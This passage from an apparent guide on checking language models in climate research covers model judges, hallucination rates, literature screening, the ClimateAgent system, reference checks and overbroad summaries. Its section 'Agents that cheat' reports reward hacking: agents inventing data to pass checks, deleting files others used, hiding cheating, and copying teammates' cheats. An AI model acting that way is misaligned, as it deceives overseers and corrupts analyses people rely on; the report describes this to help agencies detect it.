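The senior scientists' ranking is also uncertain. It is based on 72 contests, all chosen because other graders had disagreed, and its margins of error exceed 100 points. GPT-5's lead over the hybrids is within those margins. The scientists had also edited the judge's rubrics, so they were likely to agree with the judge to some extent. The best evidence that a model alone could beat the hybrids is the result for Claude Opus 4.1, the only model that all three sets of graders rated above them.

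### What goes wrong with model judges

CLINB used a model as a judge because there were far too many comparisons for six senior academics to read. Each of the 4,147 contests took six comparisons, nearly 25,000 in all.

Earlier research had found that model judges tend to favour the answer they receive first, longer answers, and text written by language models over text written by people. The CLINB team addressed the order effect by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. To test how much the judge's detailed instructions mattered, the team also replaced them with a plain request to choose the better answer. OpenAI's o3 rose from 1,019 points to 1,504, and the hybrids fell from 945 to 567. At these scores, o3 would beat a hybrid about six times in ten with the full instructions and more than 99 times in 100 with the plain request, although about a quarter of its links were invented.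 Its neat tables and formatting probably helped.

The most important safeguard was ordinary software that tested every link. The judge received the results and an instruction to disregard any claim that depended on an invalid reference. When the team removed this step, the scores moved back towards those from the plain request. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, often failed to discount such claims even with the link results.

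The judge still often gave high marks to unsupported statements that matched the rubric. It also rated GPT-5 above o3 for images, although GPT-5 supplied none, perhaps because it marked gaps less harshly when an answer was strong overall. The rubrics were based on answers drafted with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were best at distinguishing between answers of that kind. A newer model may make mistakes that the rubrics don't cover.

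Human graders can make mistakes that a model judge avoids. On a question about data for climate risk, the senior scientists preferred a model's answer for its clarity and style. The judge preferred the hybrid answer, which discussed uncertainty more thoroughly, and marked the model's answer down for invalid references and a broken image link. The judge's choice seems better founded. A team that uses a model judge should read a sample of such disagreements before deciding whether to trust the judge or the human graders.

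### Benchmarks and the questions people ask

A model can also pass a test that has little to do with the work it will be used for. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, March 2026) compared 6,070 climate questions that people had asked language models with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark generated from textbooks. About 60% of the benchmark questions involved looking up facts, a share roughly 40 percentage points higher than among the users' questions.

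Requests for advice or help with writing were more common among users than in the ClimaQA benchmark. Users also asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which ClimaQA hardly covers, and they expected paragraphs or lists, while the benchmark's answers are numbers, short statements or multiple-choice selections. The differences in purpose and answer format remained when the researchers looked only at atmospheric science.

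The study is limited because it covers a single benchmark, a language model did the labelling, and half of the users' questions came from one French service. CLINB is closer to real use, although its scientists picked questions to suit their own fields. Still, a high score on textbook questions is weak evidence that a model can advise a council on its heatwave plan. Liu and colleagues suggest drawing test material from AR6 because its topics closely match what people ask about.

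### How often current models guess

The most useful recent figures for the models of late 2026 come from a general test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test covers factual questions in fields such as science, law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it should have admitted that it didn't know.

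Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. About 12 in 100 answers were therefore wrong, and in another 9 the model declined or answered only partly. Its hallucination rate is around 57%, since about 12 of the 21 questions it didn't get right received wrong answers. Roughly one in eight of its full answers was wrong. Everyday questions should produce fewer errors, because the firm has removed questions from the test that had become too easy.

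OpenAI's newest models guess about as often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, both at maximum reasoning effort. Google's models guess far less often. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (October 2026) that the rate rose from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. The effort setting also seems to matter, since Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 4% with medium effort.

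A model can have a low rate without knowing much, because it can decline most of the questions it can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A model that knew only 60 answers in 100 but guessed at a rate of 4% on the rest would give fewer than two wrong answers, against Fable's 12, and leave 38 questions without a full answer. A specialist who checks everything might still prefer Fable, but the cautious model could be the better choice for a public chatbot, whose users may check nothing.

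The rates also change quickly. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra guessed at a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies can also change their own published figures. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed some of its published results for Astra and went on changing others after the launch.

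### A small acceptance test

An environmental agency can use about 60 questions and a few days of work to test whether a model will answer questions from agency staff about floods and heat, which none of these scores measure. The numbers below are a reasonable starting point, but a chatbot for the public would need stricter ones.

| Type of question | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with a known answer | How much have the region's summers warmed since 1970? | 19 correct |
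| 20 that need judgement | How sure are scientists that droughts here will get worse? | 16 that both graders would accept with light editing |
| 20 that have no sound answer | How many homes in the district will flood in 2041? | 18 in which the model explains why it can't say |

Most test questions should come from emails and requests that staff have received, including requests for advice and short drafts. The agency should keep the questions private, since a company could train a model on published ones. The model should have the same search tools, documents, instructions and effort setting that it will have in use.

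Two people who know the field should grade the answers separately, without knowing which model wrote each one. Before reading any answers, they should write down what each one must contain, and they should grade content before style. At ten minutes an answer, grading takes the two of them 20 hours in total. Someone else should secretly add a few answers with planted errors, because a pass means little if the graders overlook those. It also helps to have a colleague answer ten of the questions, so that nobody rejects a model for missing a standard that the staff don't meet either.

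A model judge can take over some of the grading once it has agreed with the two people on most of these answers, especially the bad ones. It should preferably come from a different company than the model being tested, and it needs the results of an automatic link check.

The agency should set the pass mark before anyone sees the model's answers, or people will be tempted to adjust it for a model they like. It should also reject any model that makes a single error that could change a decision, such as giving a flood level for the wrong emissions scenario, even if the model meets the marks in the table.

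If a model makes no serious errors on 60 test questions, its true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 5%, which is three divided by the number of questions. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 questions without a serious error. A small test can expose a bad model, but staff will still have to check the answers of a model that passes.

The agency should repeat the test whenever the provider releases a new version or someone changes the instructions, the documents or the search tool. It can keep 40 of the questions for comparison and replace 20, drawing first on cases that went wrong in daily use. Providers may also change a model without announcing it, so someone should ask it the same ten questions every month and compare its answers with earlier ones.

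## Checking literature screening and data analysis

A language model that passes its acceptance test will still make mistakes in use. People can find many of these mistakes in literature screening and data analysis, because these tasks mostly have right answers. A reviewer can check whether a paper meets a review's criteria, and anyone with the data can recalculate a warming trend. The team has to choose which records to read and which numbers to recalculate.

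### Setting up a screening check

Before running the model, the team writes a protocol that sets out which papers count as relevant, which version of the model will sort them, what instructions it will get and how much recall the review needs. *AI-assisted evidence screening method for systematic reviews in environmental research* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes inconsistent use of criteria as a major limitation of environmental reviews, which draw on fields with different terms and study designs. For example, the criterion "studies of heat and health" leaves it unclear whether to include a paper on farm workers' productivity in hot weather.

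Two people then separately label a random set of records, using only titles and abstracts, and a third settles their disagreements. Frequent disagreement usually means a criterion is vague, which is easier to fix now than after the model has applied it 50,000 times. The team uses part of the set to improve the instructions and keeps the rest for the test, because instructions tend to work best on the records used to develop them.

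A labelled set is often too small to measure recall well. If 3% of the records are relevant, a random sample of 500 will contain about 15 relevant ones, and each one the model misses lowers its measured recall by almost seven percentage points. The team can add relevant papers it already knows, but those are probably easier to recognise.

The model then screens every record. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* explains that language models suit this step because abstracts are short, the choice is simple, and the model assesses each record separately, while people's standards can shift over months of reading. If the model also gives each record a probability of being relevant, the team can lower the cut-off to keep more papers when recall is poor.

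Next, people read a random sample of the records that the model excluded. Someone should mix in a few records that it kept and hide the model's decisions, because readers who know that every record was excluded will expect to find nothing relevant.

The protocol also needs a stopping rule, which sets when the team may stop reading. The rule matters most in active learning, where software learns from each human decision and moves the most promising papers to the top of the list, as described in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025). Readers start at the top and eventually reach a long run of irrelevant papers.

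A run of, say, 50 irrelevant papers is not enough to justify stopping. If about one paper in 17 were relevant, such a run would still occur one time in 20, and stopping with 10,000 papers unread would miss nearly 600 relevant ones. The real loss is probably smaller because the unread papers rank lower, and checking a random sample of them would show how much smaller.

### What screening studies have found

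In *Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening*, Nykvist, Macura and colleagues (2025) had three 2023 versions of GPT screen almost 12,000 records on electric vehicle charging stations, using the same criteria as the human screeners. They concluded that the models did remarkably well. In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for efficient systematic reviews*, Nicholson Thomas, Roche and Grêt-Regamey were also positive about GPT-3.5, although it missed 17% of the relevant papers in their review of ecosystem condition.

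Medical researchers have published more detailed figures. The table puts them next to the ecosystem result.

| Review | Model | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem condition | GPT-3.5 | 83% |
| Treatments for anhedonia (loss of pleasure) | GPT-4o | 100% of studies in the final review |
| 23 Cochrane health reviews | Best set-ups of six models | 76–100% |
| Five medical reviews | Llama 3.1 | 90–100% |
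| The same five | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90–100% |
| The same five | Qwen 2.5 | 77–89% |
| Overcrowded emergency departments | Llama 3.3 | 67.5% |
| The same review | Llama 4 Scout | 80% |

All of these models are old by now, and newer ones may do better, but the spread in recall is still a good reason for each team to measure it on its own review. In the five medical reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, the model with the lowest recall also saved the most work, because a model that rejects more papers leaves fewer to read. A team that chose its model by hours saved would therefore have picked the one that missed the largest share of relevant papers.

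Recall also depends on which list of papers the model's choices are compared with. The anhedonia study, *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, found that GPT-4o kept every paper that ended up in the review, but between 58% and 100% of those that people had kept after reading the abstract. People keep doubtful papers at that stage and drop many of them after reading the full text. The final list is therefore the better standard for judging whether the model lost anything important. It is also much shorter, so a perfect score may be based on a few dozen papers.

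Precision, the share of kept papers that are relevant, can be much lower in real use than in a test. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, the source of the Cochrane figures, first tested its models on 800 records with a balanced mix of relevant and irrelevant papers, where precision reached 93%. On 119,695 real search results, precision was between 0.4% and 9.6%, because relevant papers were so rare. People would have to read between 10 and 250 kept papers to find each relevant one.

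Overall agreement with a human is the least trustworthy measure of a model's screening performance. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on human decisions and report 86.4% agreement with the human coder on 8,277 studies, with a recall of 91.2%. These percentages imply that about 34 of the studies were relevant, and that the model kept 31 of them along with more than 1,100 irrelevant ones. Rejecting every study would have produced 99.6% agreement with the coder while finding none of the relevant studies.

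Human screeners also miss relevant papers. On the 800 balanced records, the best human recall was 77.5%, while the best model found every relevant record. In a talk for the German health institute IQWiG, Vembye said that GPT models can match or beat the typical second screener in a high-quality review. This suggests a cautious approach in which a person and a model both screen every record, and any paper that either keeps goes forward. But this saves the time of only one of the two human screeners, which is not enough for a team facing 50,000 records.

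Letting the model exclude papers alone saves more work. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* judged its two Llama models too inaccurate for that, and had people decide whenever the models disagreed or had low confidence. This catches doubtful cases but misses papers that both models wrongly reject with high confidence. Finding those requires checking a sample of the excluded records.

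### Estimating how many studies the model missed

Suppose a search on climate adaptation returns 50,000 records. The model excludes 46,000 and keeps 4,000. People read the 4,000 and find that 1,600 are relevant, a precision of 40%. To estimate how many relevant papers the model wrongly excluded, they read a random sample of 1,500 excluded records and find three that are relevant.

Three in 1,500 is 0.2%. If the same share holds for all 46,000 excluded records, the model excluded about 92 relevant papers. The search would then have returned 1,692 relevant papers, of which the model kept 1,600, giving a recall of 1,600 divided by 1,692, or about 95%.

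Three is a small number, however, and another random sample might easily have contained one relevant paper or six. The team therefore also calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the share of relevant papers at which a sample of 1,500 would contain three or fewer only 5% of the time. Most statistical software can calculate it with the "exact", or Clopper–Pearson, method. Here the bound is about 0.52%, at which the average sample would contain nearly eight relevant papers. At that share, the 46,000 records would include about 238 missed papers. The total would then be 1,838, so recall may be as low as 87%.

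A team that promised 95% recall in its protocol can't claim to have shown it. Even if the sample had contained no relevant papers, the upper bound would have been 92 missed papers, still slightly too many. Reading more records narrows the range, but slowly. If the team read 3,000 records and found six relevant papers, the estimate would stay at 92 missed papers and the lower limit for recall would rise to about 90%.

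The sample size belongs in the protocol because people who keep adding records until the result looks good will get a bound that is too optimistic. If the planned sample gives a poor result, the team can lower the cut-off, have people read the extra papers the model now keeps, and draw a new sample from the papers it still excludes.

The calculation assumes that the people reading the sample recognise every relevant paper. If they recognise only 80%, the best estimate of missed papers rises from 92 to 115. The calculation also leaves out papers that the search never returned. In McGuire's test of AI search tools, the best one initially found 41% of the relevant articles. If a search finds 80% of the relevant papers and the screening keeps 95% of those, the review includes about 76% of all relevant papers.

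Someone should also read the three missed papers closely. If all three have abstracts translated from Spanish, the model may be wrongly excluding research from a whole region, which could change the review's conclusions even with recall at 95%. The team can check for this by drawing a separate sample of excluded papers from those regions or languages.

### Checking extracted data

Once the team has selected its papers, a model can extract data from them, such as the size of an effect, the number of field plots and the years of the study. Researchers have tested models on this task less often than on screening.

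Sampling also works for checking extracted data. If the team extracts ten values from each of 1,600 papers, it has 16,000 values to check. Two people look up 300 of them in the papers, without seeing the model's answers, and find that the model got six wrong. That is an error rate of 2%, or around 320 errors in the full table, and the upper bound is about twice as high. The 300 values should come from many papers, because a model that misreads one table may get all ten values from that paper wrong.

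Some errors matter far more than others. Papers often report a standard error, which describes how precisely the researchers know an average. A language model may record it as a standard deviation, which describes how much the individual measurements vary. With 100 measurements, the standard deviation is ten times as large as the standard error. An analysis that weights studies by their precision, as most do, could give this study 100 times the weight it should have. A team should therefore check every value of this kind for the studies with the most weight, and use the sample for the rest.

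Reviewers also save time if the model quotes the sentence or table row each number came from. Ordinary software can check whether the quotation appears in the paper, so a person only has to judge whether the model read the passage correctly.

### Screening projects for environmental impact

In planning, "screening" means deciding whether a proposed project, such as a quarry or a wind farm, needs an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of its likely effects before it is approved. *Large Language Model-assisted EIA screening*, which involved the University of East Anglia, tested GPT models on this decision. The models showed promise but struggled with large, complicated proposals with several features that could trigger an assessment, where a wrong answer could also do the most damage.

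The study was a trial, so it can't show how planning authorities check such outputs in real cases. As in literature screening, though, one kind of mistake is harder to notice than the other. A developer who has to pay for an unnecessary assessment will probably complain, but if the model wrongly rules out an assessment, nobody studies the effects and the mistake may never be discovered.

An officer should therefore review every "no". The model can help by listing each trigger with the passage in the application that it relied on. The officer can then measure the distance to the nearest protected wetland on a map, which takes a minute. The officer also has to judge whether the project's effects on that wetland are likely to be significant.

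### ClimateAgent and the missing band of moisture

*CLIMATEAGENT* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents for climate data analysis, built at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and running mainly on GPT-5. One agent plans the work, and others download data, write the analysis code and produce a report with figures.

The team tested ClimateAgent on 85 tasks in six fields, from drought to tropical cyclones. GPT-4o scored each report from 1 to 10 by comparing it with one written by experts. ClimateAgent averaged 8.32, GitHub Copilot 6.27 and GPT-5 alone 3.26. Since the tested version of Copilot also used GPT-5, most of the difference must come from how the systems organised the work.

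Experts then graded reports from all six fields. In five of them, their scores differed from the judge's by only 0.3 to 0.55 points on average. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain, the average gap was 1.9 points. In one of these reports, the map left out the main band and its hotspots. The text was as well organised as the specialist's, and Li and colleagues suspect that the judge gave the text too much weight. The 1.9-point gap is much larger than ClimateAgent's lead over Copilot in that field, 7.32 to 6.78, so the experts might not have ranked ClimateAgent first.

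Most programming errors are easy to notice because they stop the program. Li and colleagues sorted 35 of GPT-5's failures and found mismatched tables, badly formed data requests and broken syntax. ClimateAgent is good at repairing such errors. According to its logs for 25 tasks, 20 needed at least one retry, and one needed 43 retries for its report and figures alone.

A system that retries until its code runs may accept code that runs but is wrong. ClimateAgent, for example, can write up to eight scripts to download data. These scripts may interpret the region, variable or averaging period differently, and the system uses the first one that works. A model also reviews the analysis code for scientific mistakes, but in the published algorithm a step counts as a success once the code runs, whatever the review concluded.

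The paper's headline figure of 100% completed tasks can't cover every run of the system. The appendix describes a cyclone analysis that ended without a report after three failed attempts, because one agent looked for a file in the wrong folder.

A sample report in the paper, on heavy rain around Guangzhou and Hong Kong in September 2023, has a less obvious fault. It names rainfall data as its only source, yet it says the rain overwhelmed drainage systems in Dongguan. That may well be true, but rainfall totals can't show it.

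### Checking an agent's analysis

Suppose an agency asks an agent whether days with more than 25 mm of rain have become more common in a river basin since 1980. The agent downloads data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model, and returns a trend and a chart.

A colleague should first rerun the code from the raw data in an empty folder. If the trend changes, or the code needs a file that nobody can explain, the agency can't use the result. ClimateAgent makes a rerun easier than many systems do because it saves its plan, scripts, data and error logs. A rerun confirms only that this code produced the trend, because any mistake in the code will produce the same wrong result again.

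The colleague then tests the agent's result on a storm that everyone at the agency remembers, adding up the 24 hourly figures for one place herself. Her total should match the agent's exactly. It should also be in the same range as the local rain gauge reading, but not identical, because ERA5 gives averages over large squares of land.

This test catches many mistakes with units. ERA5 records rain in metres, so the code has to convert it to millimetres and then add up the hourly figures, not average them. Averaging would turn a day with 240 mm of rain into one with 10 mm, and the basin would appear to have hardly any heavy rain. Similar mistakes can occur with emissions data, because a tonne of carbon corresponds to about 3.7 tonnes of CO2 and both units are in common use.

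If the analysis compares temperatures, she also needs to check the baseline, the period from which warming is measured. According to AR6, the years 1995 to 2014 were about 0.85°C warmer than 1850 to 1900, so "two degrees of warming" since the later period is almost three degrees since the earlier one. For projections, she should open the data files to confirm which emissions scenario they contain rather than rely on the chart's title, which the agent wrote.

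She should look at the figures before she reads the text, so that she forms her own view of what they show. A specialist would notice that the map lacked an expected atmospheric river. Someone without that knowledge can at least plot one map from the saved data with a different program and compare the two versions.

Some choices have no single right answer, such as the first year of the trend or how to treat missing days. Rerunning the analysis with a different choice helps show whether the result depends on it. If heavy rain has increased since 1980 but not since 1985, the report has to include both results.

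A second agent, from a different company, can also do the whole analysis from the original question without seeing the first agent's code. If the two results differ, someone has to find out why. Matching results are encouraging, but both agents may have made the same wrong assumption.

### Agents that cheat

Besides making mistakes, agents sometimes find ways to pass a check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent that fails to download rainfall data might invent plausible numbers so that the rest of its code will run.

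*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

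Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the worst result was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example he gives, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

None of these rates were measured on climate work, where they could be higher or lower. But they differ so much between models that an agency should compare them before choosing one. An office that runs 500 analyses a year would have about four with cheating in them at a rate of 0.8%, and 40 at a rate of 8%.

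Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when models cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, they often failed to admit it.

Tests work better when they are hidden from the agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that work would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see, 33% cheated in the first round. The agency should therefore keep some of its known values, such as the total for the remembered storm, out of the agent's instructions and files.

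Cheating also spread between agents. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. ClimateAgent passes earlier scripts to the agents that work on later steps, so those agents could copy a shortcut from the download step throughout the rest of the analysis. Anyone who finds a shortcut should delete the script from the shared folder and restart from the last clean step, because marking the script as wrong may not stop other agents from copying it.

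Limiting what an agent can access or change also helps. The published version of ClimateAgent runs its code with all the permissions of the person who started it. Li and colleagues recommend running the code in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible. For the rainfall analysis, the agent would be able to read the raw data but not change them.

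## Checking references, claims, numbers and stated confidence

When a model extracts data, most errors are mismatches between the value in the table and the value in the paper. A written answer can go wrong in more ways. It may cite a reference that doesn't exist or that concerns something else, or give a correct number from a different emissions scenario. Even a careful reader can miss such errors, so it works better to check the answer's parts one at a time, starting with the quickest to check.

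### One paragraph, six steps

Suppose a council asks a model about flood risk in a coastal town, Port Ellery, and gets the reply below. The town and the two local studies are fictional, but the IPCC figures are real.

> According to the IPCC's 2021 report, sea level at Port Ellery will rise by 0.77 metres by 2100. Hale and Oduya (2022) found that salt water has already ruined a third of the district's farmland. Lindqvist (2023) showed that restoring the saltmarsh would cut flood damage by 40%.

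The officer who checks the reply first splits it into single claims and gives each one a row in a spreadsheet, whether or not it has a reference. Here, three sentences contain five claims. The second sentence contains one claim about how much farmland is ruined and another about the cause. The third contains a result from Lindqvist's study and the assumption that the same would happen in Port Ellery. Words such as "because" and "would" often introduce claims that are easy to miss.

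Next she checks that each reference exists by looking for it on the publisher's website. She compares the authors, title, year and page numbers, because a working link may lead to a different paper. She finds the IPCC report and Lindqvist's study. Hale and Oduya are both soil scientists, but they never wrote a paper together, and the page numbers given for their paper belong to an article about earthworms. The claim about farmland might still be true, so she asks the district for its soil survey and leaves the sentence out until she has it. If she asked the model for a replacement reference, she would have to check that too.

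She then opens Lindqvist's paper to see whether it supports the claim, and copies the relevant passage into her spreadsheet. Lindqvist measured the height of waves, which fell by 40% as they crossed a saltmarsh in Denmark. The paper doesn't discuss the cost of damage. She could not have confirmed this from the abstract alone, because it mentions both "40%" and "flood protection".

The fourth step is to compare the number, unit, baseline, scenario and region with the source. The number and unit match the IPCC report, but 0.77 metres is the central estimate for the global average under very high emissions, measured from the 1995–2014 average. Under intermediate emissions, the central estimate is 0.56 metres. The reply omits the baseline and scenario, and it applies a global figure to one town, where the land may be sinking or rising. The officer checks each of the five separately because people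 tend to stop looking once they find the right number in the source.

Then she compares the stated confidence with the source. "Will rise by 0.77 metres" gives no uncertainty, but the IPCC gives a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for that scenario, with medium confidence. Lindqvist studied a single site and wrote only that marshes "may" protect other coasts, but the model changed "may" to "would".

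Finally, she asks what contrary evidence is missing, which is the hardest step because nothing in the reply points to it. The IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It had low confidence in this projection because scientists poorly understand some ice-sheet processes, but a council about to build a sea wall would want to know about it. For the saltmarsh, she searches for studies in which marshes failed to reduce flooding, and asks a coastal engineer whether the Danish result would hold in a severe storm. She could keep searching indefinitely, so she spends at most an hour on each claim that the council's decision depends on.

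After the check, this is left of the reply:

> If emissions are very high, global average sea level is likely to be 0.63 to 1.01 metres higher in 2100 than in 1995–2014 (medium confidence). A rise approaching 2 metres is possible (low confidence). The rise at Port Ellery may be larger or smaller than the average. At one site in Denmark, Lindqvist (2023) found that waves lost 40% of their height as they crossed a saltmarsh, but did not study flood damage.

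This version answers less of the council's question, but the council can now see that it still needs a local sea-level projection and a source on the farmland.

### How many references to check

Opening every reference in a long report takes days, so people often check a random sample. If a list has N references, F of them fabricated, and someone checks n at random, the chance of missing every fabricated one is:

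(N − F)/N × (N − F − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − F − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

If 6 of the 67 references in a list are fabricated, a reviewer who checks them in random order has to check 26 to have at least a 95% chance of finding a fabricated one. The chance that the first reference is genuine is 61 in 67. If it is, the chance that the second is also genuine is 60 in 66, and so on. The chance that every reference checked so far is genuine falls to 5.3% after 25 references and 4.5% after 26. A reviewer who checked only ten would miss all six fabricated references more than a third of the time.

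For a list with 26 faulty references among 492, the same formula gives a sample of 53. Both pairs of counts come from official reports. The second list is seven times as long as the first but needs only about twice the sample, because the share of bad references affects the sample size much more than the length of the list does. If 10% to 25% of the references were invented, as in the CLINB test, a sample of 11 to 29 from a long list would be enough.

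Nobody knows F in advance, so the checker has to decide the smallest number of fabricated references she wants to be able to detect. If that number is one, she has to check 64 of the 67 references, and might as well check them all. At two minutes each, that takes a little over two hours. Checking 492 references takes 16 hours, so it makes sense to use software to look up the identification numbers that most journal articles have, then check by hand the references that don't match.

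A reviewer who finds one fabricated reference should check the whole list. A wrong year may be a typing error, but a reference to a paper that doesn't exist shows that somebody added it without opening the paper, and the other references may have been added the same way. The sample will also have missed some fabricated references. In the example with 67 references, six of them fabricated, a sample of 26 would contain two or three of the fabricated ones on average, leaving three or four unchecked.

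A sample without fabricated references is weaker evidence than it seems. If a reviewer checks 26 of 67 references and finds none fabricated, the other 41 could still plausibly include five that are. More importantly, this check covers only the second of the six steps, and Lindqvist's paper would have passed it.

To learn how often the references support the text, the checker has to sample claims rather than references, since one reference may be cited for six different sentences. She reads the cited passage for each sampled claim. Even if 30 claims in a row hold up, the true share of unsupported claims could still be as high as about 10%, so it is better to check every claim that a decision depends on and sample only the rest.

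### Errors that survive when the model has the documents

Retrieval-augmented generation makes the second step easier because the model can cite pages in the documents it receives. Fabricated references should become rare, but the software may still retrieve the wrong passage, and the model may misread the right one or leave a qualifier out of its answer.

Software often fails to find the right passage. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in early 2026 in which computer systems had to find scientific abstracts that support or refute claims from social media. The five abstracts chosen by the best entry included 44% of the relevant ones on average. The figure is low partly because a claim had about six relevant abstracts on average, more than five choices could include. The organisers also had no human labels for some of the abstracts the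 systems found, and a few of those were probably relevant. Even so, when a model answers from five passages, the one that matters may not be among them.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) attributes failures on the ClimateCheck data mainly to slang and hashtags, which share few words with scientific articles. The problem did not appear on two other datasets whose claims are worded more like the evidence. These systems should therefore fail less often on an agency's draft report than on a resident's question about "freak weather".

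In *Integrating artificial intelligence with expert knowledge in global environmental assessments*, Muccione, Vaghefi and colleagues (2024) examined how ChatClimate, then running on GPT-4, used the text it retrieved. They asked it about the acceleration of climate change, and it answered once from AR6's Synthesis Report alone and once from all the other AR6 reports. Both times it confused acceleration with the rate of change. Rapid warming is not necessarily accelerating, just as a car at a steady 100 km/h is moving fast but not accelerating. The Synthesis Report's only conclusion about acceleration concerns sea level.

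The answer about tipping points was more accurate when it was based on the Synthesis Report alone than when it was based on the much longer set of reports. Supplying more documents can therefore make an answer worse, perhaps because the software has more chances to choose the wrong passage.

The team also asked three chatbots how much of climate change is due to fossil fuels. Only ClimateQ&A reflected the full magnitude of the CO2 emissions, while ChatClimate gave a figure for the past decade. An officer who checked that figure against the cited page would find it there, and would notice the mistake only if she also compared the period it covers with the period in the question.

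These trials are small, and Muccione and colleagues judged the answers themselves, but some of them had built ChatClimate and so had little reason to exaggerate its faults. Newer models may well use "acceleration" correctly, so the trials are more useful as a guide to what to test than as evidence about current models. They suggest testing words that have a stricter meaning in science than elsewhere, and figures that are available for several periods.

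Models also drop qualifiers when they describe a scientific debate. Al Khourdajie warns that a model may present a majority view as unanimous, since established findings are more often written about that way. He advises users to go back to the IPCC's own summaries, and developers to have their tools quote key findings word for word, including the confidence terms. Even an exact quotation can come from a poorly chosen passage, so the checker should still read the surrounding paragraphs and search the document for other passages on the same subject.

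### Summaries that claim too much

When language models summarize research, they often leave out the details that limit a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the models had turned a result about the people in a study into a statement about people in general, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

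One of the abstracts reported that exposure to climate disinformation weakened the climate beliefs of "participants" in experiments. ChatGPT-4's summary omitted the participants and changed the past tense to the present, stating that disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change".

The table shows the results for 100 medical abstracts and the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained a broad conclusion of one of the three kinds.

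| Model | Broad conclusions in 100 summaries, plain request | The same, with a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies led to worse summaries from every model in the table tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the models, the instruction roughly doubled the odds that a summary would draw a broad conclusion, and nobody knows why. An agency that adds "be accurate" to its standard instructions should test whether the summaries improve.

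The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries, so brevity alone doesn't explain the problem. But these specialists were writing for other specialists, and a press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often than they did.

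Peters and Chin-Yee counted any conclusion broader than the original, whether or not the evidence justified it, so the percentages don't measure how many summaries were false. In one example, the finding that coffee "did not" cause more irregular heartbeats in a trial became a statement that coffee "does not" cause them, and many scientists would write the same. All the models are now old, and most of the material was medical.

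However, the same changes can do harm in climate work. Suppose researchers found that heat reduced wheat yields on unirrigated farms in one Indian state between 2005 and 2015. "Heat reduces wheat yields in India" is shorter and may be roughly true, but it omits that the farms were unirrigated, which is the detail a ministry planning irrigation most needs. Recommendations are a particular problem for IPCC material, because the panel's reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

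Before reading a summary, a checker can mark in the source who or what the researchers studied, where, when and under which conditions. She then looks for each of these details in the summary and decides whether any omission matters. If she reads the summary first, its broader wording will already seem natural.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, may help. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, a common setting. Most chat websites don't let users change the temperature, so this mainly applies to teams that build their own tools.

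### Guessing a confidence level and looking it up

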